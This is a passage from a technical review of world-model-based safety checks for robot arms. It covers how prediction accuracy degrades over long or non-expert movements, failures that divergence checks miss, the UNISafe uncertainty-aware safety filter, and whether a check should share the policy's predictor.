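Scores also fell as the videos got longer. GE-Sim 2.0's overall score, which averages the physical, position and image-quality scores, fell from 86.1 over the first ten seconds to 63.4 over two minutes. The other four models ended between 26.7 and 35.1. Cosmos 3 was the best of those four for the first minute, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds, so the model that is more accurate over a short video may be less accurate over a longer one.

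The ranking also changed with the robot. Over full episodes, Cosmos 3 had the lowest physical score of the five models on the AgiBot but the highest on the YAM, at 62.9. GE-Sim 2.0 scored 49.4 on the YAM. Its developers had pretrained it on an earlier AgiBot robot, and the YAM training data came from different scenes. A developer who moves a check to another robot therefore needs to test the predictor again.

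These scores do not measure how a one-second check would perform. The shortest period Duan and colleagues report is ten seconds, and a check that restarts from each new image avoids most of the compounding error. They also did not label collisions or drops as hazards. The gap between arm and object is more relevant because it is already large in the first 30 seconds.

### Movements that no expert made

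A safety check is most useful when the policy does something that an expert would not, but most predictors learn mainly from expert demonstrations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six world models on 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated tasks. They ran each sequence in the simulator to find out what it really did. The sequences came from five sources:

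- expert demonstrations
- expert actions replayed from a different starting scene
- expert actions with small changes
- actions chosen by a learned policy
- other actions within the robot's physical limits

Another network estimated the gripper's position and rotation from each generated video, and a distance measure was used to compare this path with the real one. The network's own error was about 3 mm, small enough for this comparison.

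All six models did worse on the four kinds of non-expert action. The error in the gripper's path, which combines position and rotation, rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cm. For comparison, one of the accidents that Shan and colleagues staged on a real arm was an approach aimed 3 cm too low. The share of videos with serious visual faults, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. A safety check could detect these faults, but a clean video of the wrong movement is more dangerous because it contains no sign of the mistake.

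The test probably understates the safety problem because it measures only the gripper's path, which is easier to predict than what happens to the objects. The distance measure also tolerates differences in timing, so a video in which the gripper opens slightly early could still score well.

*DreamTrue* (2026) reports a similar test that includes objects. When the model EnerVerse-AC received actions that differed from the recorded ones, the defect rate was 1.25% for the robot's body, 49.4% for objects and 48.1% for interactions between the two.

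Broader training data reduces these errors. After Chen and colleagues retrained all six models on a mixture of expert and non-expert actions, every model had a lower path error and a smaller share of faulty videos. The path error of the most accurate model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, fell from 1.9 to 1.3 cm. They also built WorldSync, a model trained partly on pairs of runs that start from the same scene but use different actions. Part of its training loss compares the difference between the two predictions with the difference between the two real outcomes. This directly penalises a model that ignores the action, because such a model predicts no difference.

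In a smaller test on ten tasks, training on broader data reduced the path error from 3.1 to 2.0 cm. Adding the paired runs and a second training signal based on the gripper's future position reduced it to 1.4 cm. In the main comparison, WorldSync's combined score for path error and visual faults was close to that of the best retrained competing model, but Cosmos-Predict2.5 had a lower path error than WorldSync.

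### Failures without a clear mismatch

An execution-time check can catch a bad forecast only if the mistake shows up in the comparison. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, examined how often this happens in a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube to match a goal image. The baseline planner uses a latent world model called LeWM. It samples many action sequences, predicts the final latent for each and calculates a cost,

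c = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted latent and z_g is the latent of the goal image. After refining the search several times, the robot runs the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

LeWM's planner failed in 52 of 150 episodes. In 35 of these failures, the predicted cost when the robot planned again was more than five times as high as before it moved. The plan had looked good, but the same model rated the situation as much worse once it had an image of the result. In the other 17, the cost did not rise that much.

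The planner's search can produce such jumps. It picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to pick one whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 100 sequences all have a true cost of 10, and the predictions are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the 100 predictions will typically be about 2.5. When the robot runs that sequence, the cost is 10, about four times the prediction, even though the model does not underestimate costs on average. The same effect can weaken any system that generates many plans and picks the one with the best prediction.

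The 17 failures without a clear rise can have several causes. The planner may have found no good plan and the model may have correctly predicted a poor outcome, so the cost was high both before and after. A limit on the cost itself could catch such a case. The run may also have gone wrong gradually, with only a small rise each time. Or the encoder may have discarded the detail that mattered, so that a badly placed cube and a well placed one had nearly the same latent.

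If the model correctly predicts a failure, divergence between prediction and observation cannot flag it, because the two agree. The system also needs to judge whether the outcome is acceptable. That judgment fails too if it is based on a latent representation that doesn't capture the relevant fact.

The figure of 17 in 52 is not a general miss rate for divergence checks, because two latents can be equally far from the goal but far from each other. Comparing the latents directly might have flagged some of those failures. The cost ratio is also somewhat higher even without a prediction error, because it compares the end of one search with the start of the next. Zhang, Du and colleagues used the ratio only to sort failures, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

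They also replaced LeWM with their own predictor, SALT. For a fixed action, SALT's next latent is a matrix times the current latent plus a constant, so the effect of an earlier error does not depend on the current scene. Training feeds SALT its own predictions for five steps. With SALT, failures with a sharp rise in cost fell from 35 to 3, and other failures fell from 17 to 6. Yet SALT's one-step error was 1.5 to 2.2 times LeWM's across four test environments. Engineers who choose a check's predictor by its one-step accuracy could therefore choose the worse one.

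### Treating uncertainty as a failure

A robot could avoid many bad forecasts if it knew when its predictor was likely to be wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add a way to detect this to the basic latent safety filter, which hands control to a safety policy when failure could become unavoidable. They illustrate the problem with a simulated car that must stay out of a region missing from the world model's training data. When the car enters that region in the model's forecast, the forecast suddenly places the car somewhere safe, so the basic filter does not intervene.

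Their method, UNISafe, trains several small networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random settings. Where there is plenty of data, they should make similar predictions. Where there is little, nothing forces them to agree. Each network outputs a normal distribution, and UNISafe measures their disagreement as

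u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

with H(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

The subtraction separates ignorance from ordinary randomness. Suppose two networks predict where a sliding mug will stop. If both predict 10 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the outcome is uncertain but the networks agree, so u = 0. If one predicts 8 cm and the other 12 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

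UNISafe chooses the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recordings left out of training. For each recording, it takes a high quantile of u over the steps, such as the value that 95% of steps do not exceed. It then sets ε at a high quantile of these values across recordings. With both levels at 95%, at least 95% of new runs like those in the recordings should have no more than 5% of their steps above ε. Like other conformal thresholds set on normal runs, ε limits false alarms but not misses.

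UNISafe then changes the failure margin, the number that is negative when a scene counts as failed:

new margin = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is the learned margin for visible failures and κ is a positive scaling constant. Suppose a scene looks safe, with ℓ(z) = 0.8, but u = 0.7, ε = 0.5 and κ = 1. The new margin is min(0.8, −0.2) = −0.2, so the scene counts as a failure. The filter uses this margin in the same safety Bellman equation as before. It can therefore intervene several steps before the robot reaches a situation that the model cannot predict, while there is still a familiar way out.

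The measure has to include the action. In the car simulation, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states when it used disagreement about the next step. A version that only checked whether the predicted latent was unusual recognised 56%, because a false forecast can look normal. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 also reduced the first filter's rate from 95% to 43%.

Seo and colleagues then tested a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They used 1,000 starting positions:

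| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Basic latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Variance of the networks' predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the basic filter, a much larger difference than chance would explain, but it overrode the task policy in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the basic filter. The variance-based version had slightly fewer failures, a difference that could be due to chance, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

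An operator played Jenga by remotely controlling a real robot arm. The training data contained 720 recordings, only 90 of them failures, so it lacked most of the ways the tower can fall. In a test with 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse, the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the basic filter. UNISafe also let the operator tilt and pull blocks carefully without constant interruptions.

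Like the basic filter, UNISafe has no guarantee for the complete system, because the statistical limit covers only the detection of unfamiliar steps. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state, with no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. A hand that suddenly appears in the picture breaks that assumption.

A forecast can be wrong even when u is low. All the networks learn from the same recordings through the same encoder, so they can make the same mistake. For example, if the encoder does not represent how hard the gripper presses, the networks' disagreement cannot show uncertainty about it. The networks are also separate from the world model that makes the forecast, so their disagreement may not reflect that model's uncertainty.

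### A shared predictor or a separate one

Shared mistakes also matter when engineers choose the predictor for a check. WAtcher uses the video part of its own policy to predict the outcome of each chunk, while ContactGuard and CheckVLA use separately trained world models.

Sharing the policy's predictor with the safety check avoids training and storing a second model, but it saves almost no time while the robot runs. In the only direct comparison, Shan and colleagues obtained a balanced accuracy of 89.7% with the policy's own predictor and 87.6% with a separate model of the same architecture. A much larger video model did better than both, so the predictor's quality may matter more than whether it is shared with the policy.

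A predictor that shares the policy's image features may misjudge the same scenes as the policy, which is the argument for using a separate model. For example, if those features misrepresent a transparent glass, the policy could steer the arm into the glass while the predictor shows a clear path. A separate model with different training data or sensors might represent the glass correctly.

An ordinary accuracy test can hide weaknesses that a predictor shares with the policy. Suppose a shared predictor misses 10% of hazards in such a test and a separate predictor misses 12%. The policy then proposes 100 hazardous action chunks, 30 of them because of a weakness it has in common with the shared predictor. If the shared predictor misses 80% of those 30 and 10% of the other 70, it misses 31. The separate predictor misses 12 if its miss rate stays the same.

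The closest available evidence does not support the worry about shared blind spots. Safe-Guard's hit rate was 92.5% on deliberately altered movements, and an earlier version's was 82.0% on the policy's own hazardous chunks in 400 simulated trials. The hit rate of the ContactGuard version, which uses a separate world model, fell further, from 86.1% to 69.9%. Both detectors raised fewer false alarms in those trials, so stricter thresholds may explain part of each drop. The detectors also differ in that one predicts images and the other predicts latents, so the comparison can't rule out shared blind spots.

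A better experiment would use one policy and two predictors of the same size and design, one shared with the policy and one separate from it. Both checks would use the same hazard labels and have the same false alarm rate. The test should use hazardous action chunks that the policy proposes by itself, including some in scenes with unfamiliar objects, where the policy's perception is most likely to fail. Repeating the test with separate models that differ in training data, encoders or cameras would show which kind of separation matters, since a second model trained on the same demonstrations may have the same gaps as the first.

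Researchers should also report how often both checks miss the same hazard. Suppose one check misses 10% of hazards and the other misses 12%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss only 1.2% of hazards, but if they miss the same 8%, the second model adds little protection. Some overlap is inevitable because small slips are hard for any predictor to catch, so a pair of separate models would be a useful baseline.

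Such a test is feasible in simulation. In the 400 trials, about 1.8% of the policy's proposals were hazardous, so collecting 1,000 hazardous chunks would take roughly 56,000 proposals, or about 15 hours of simulated movement.
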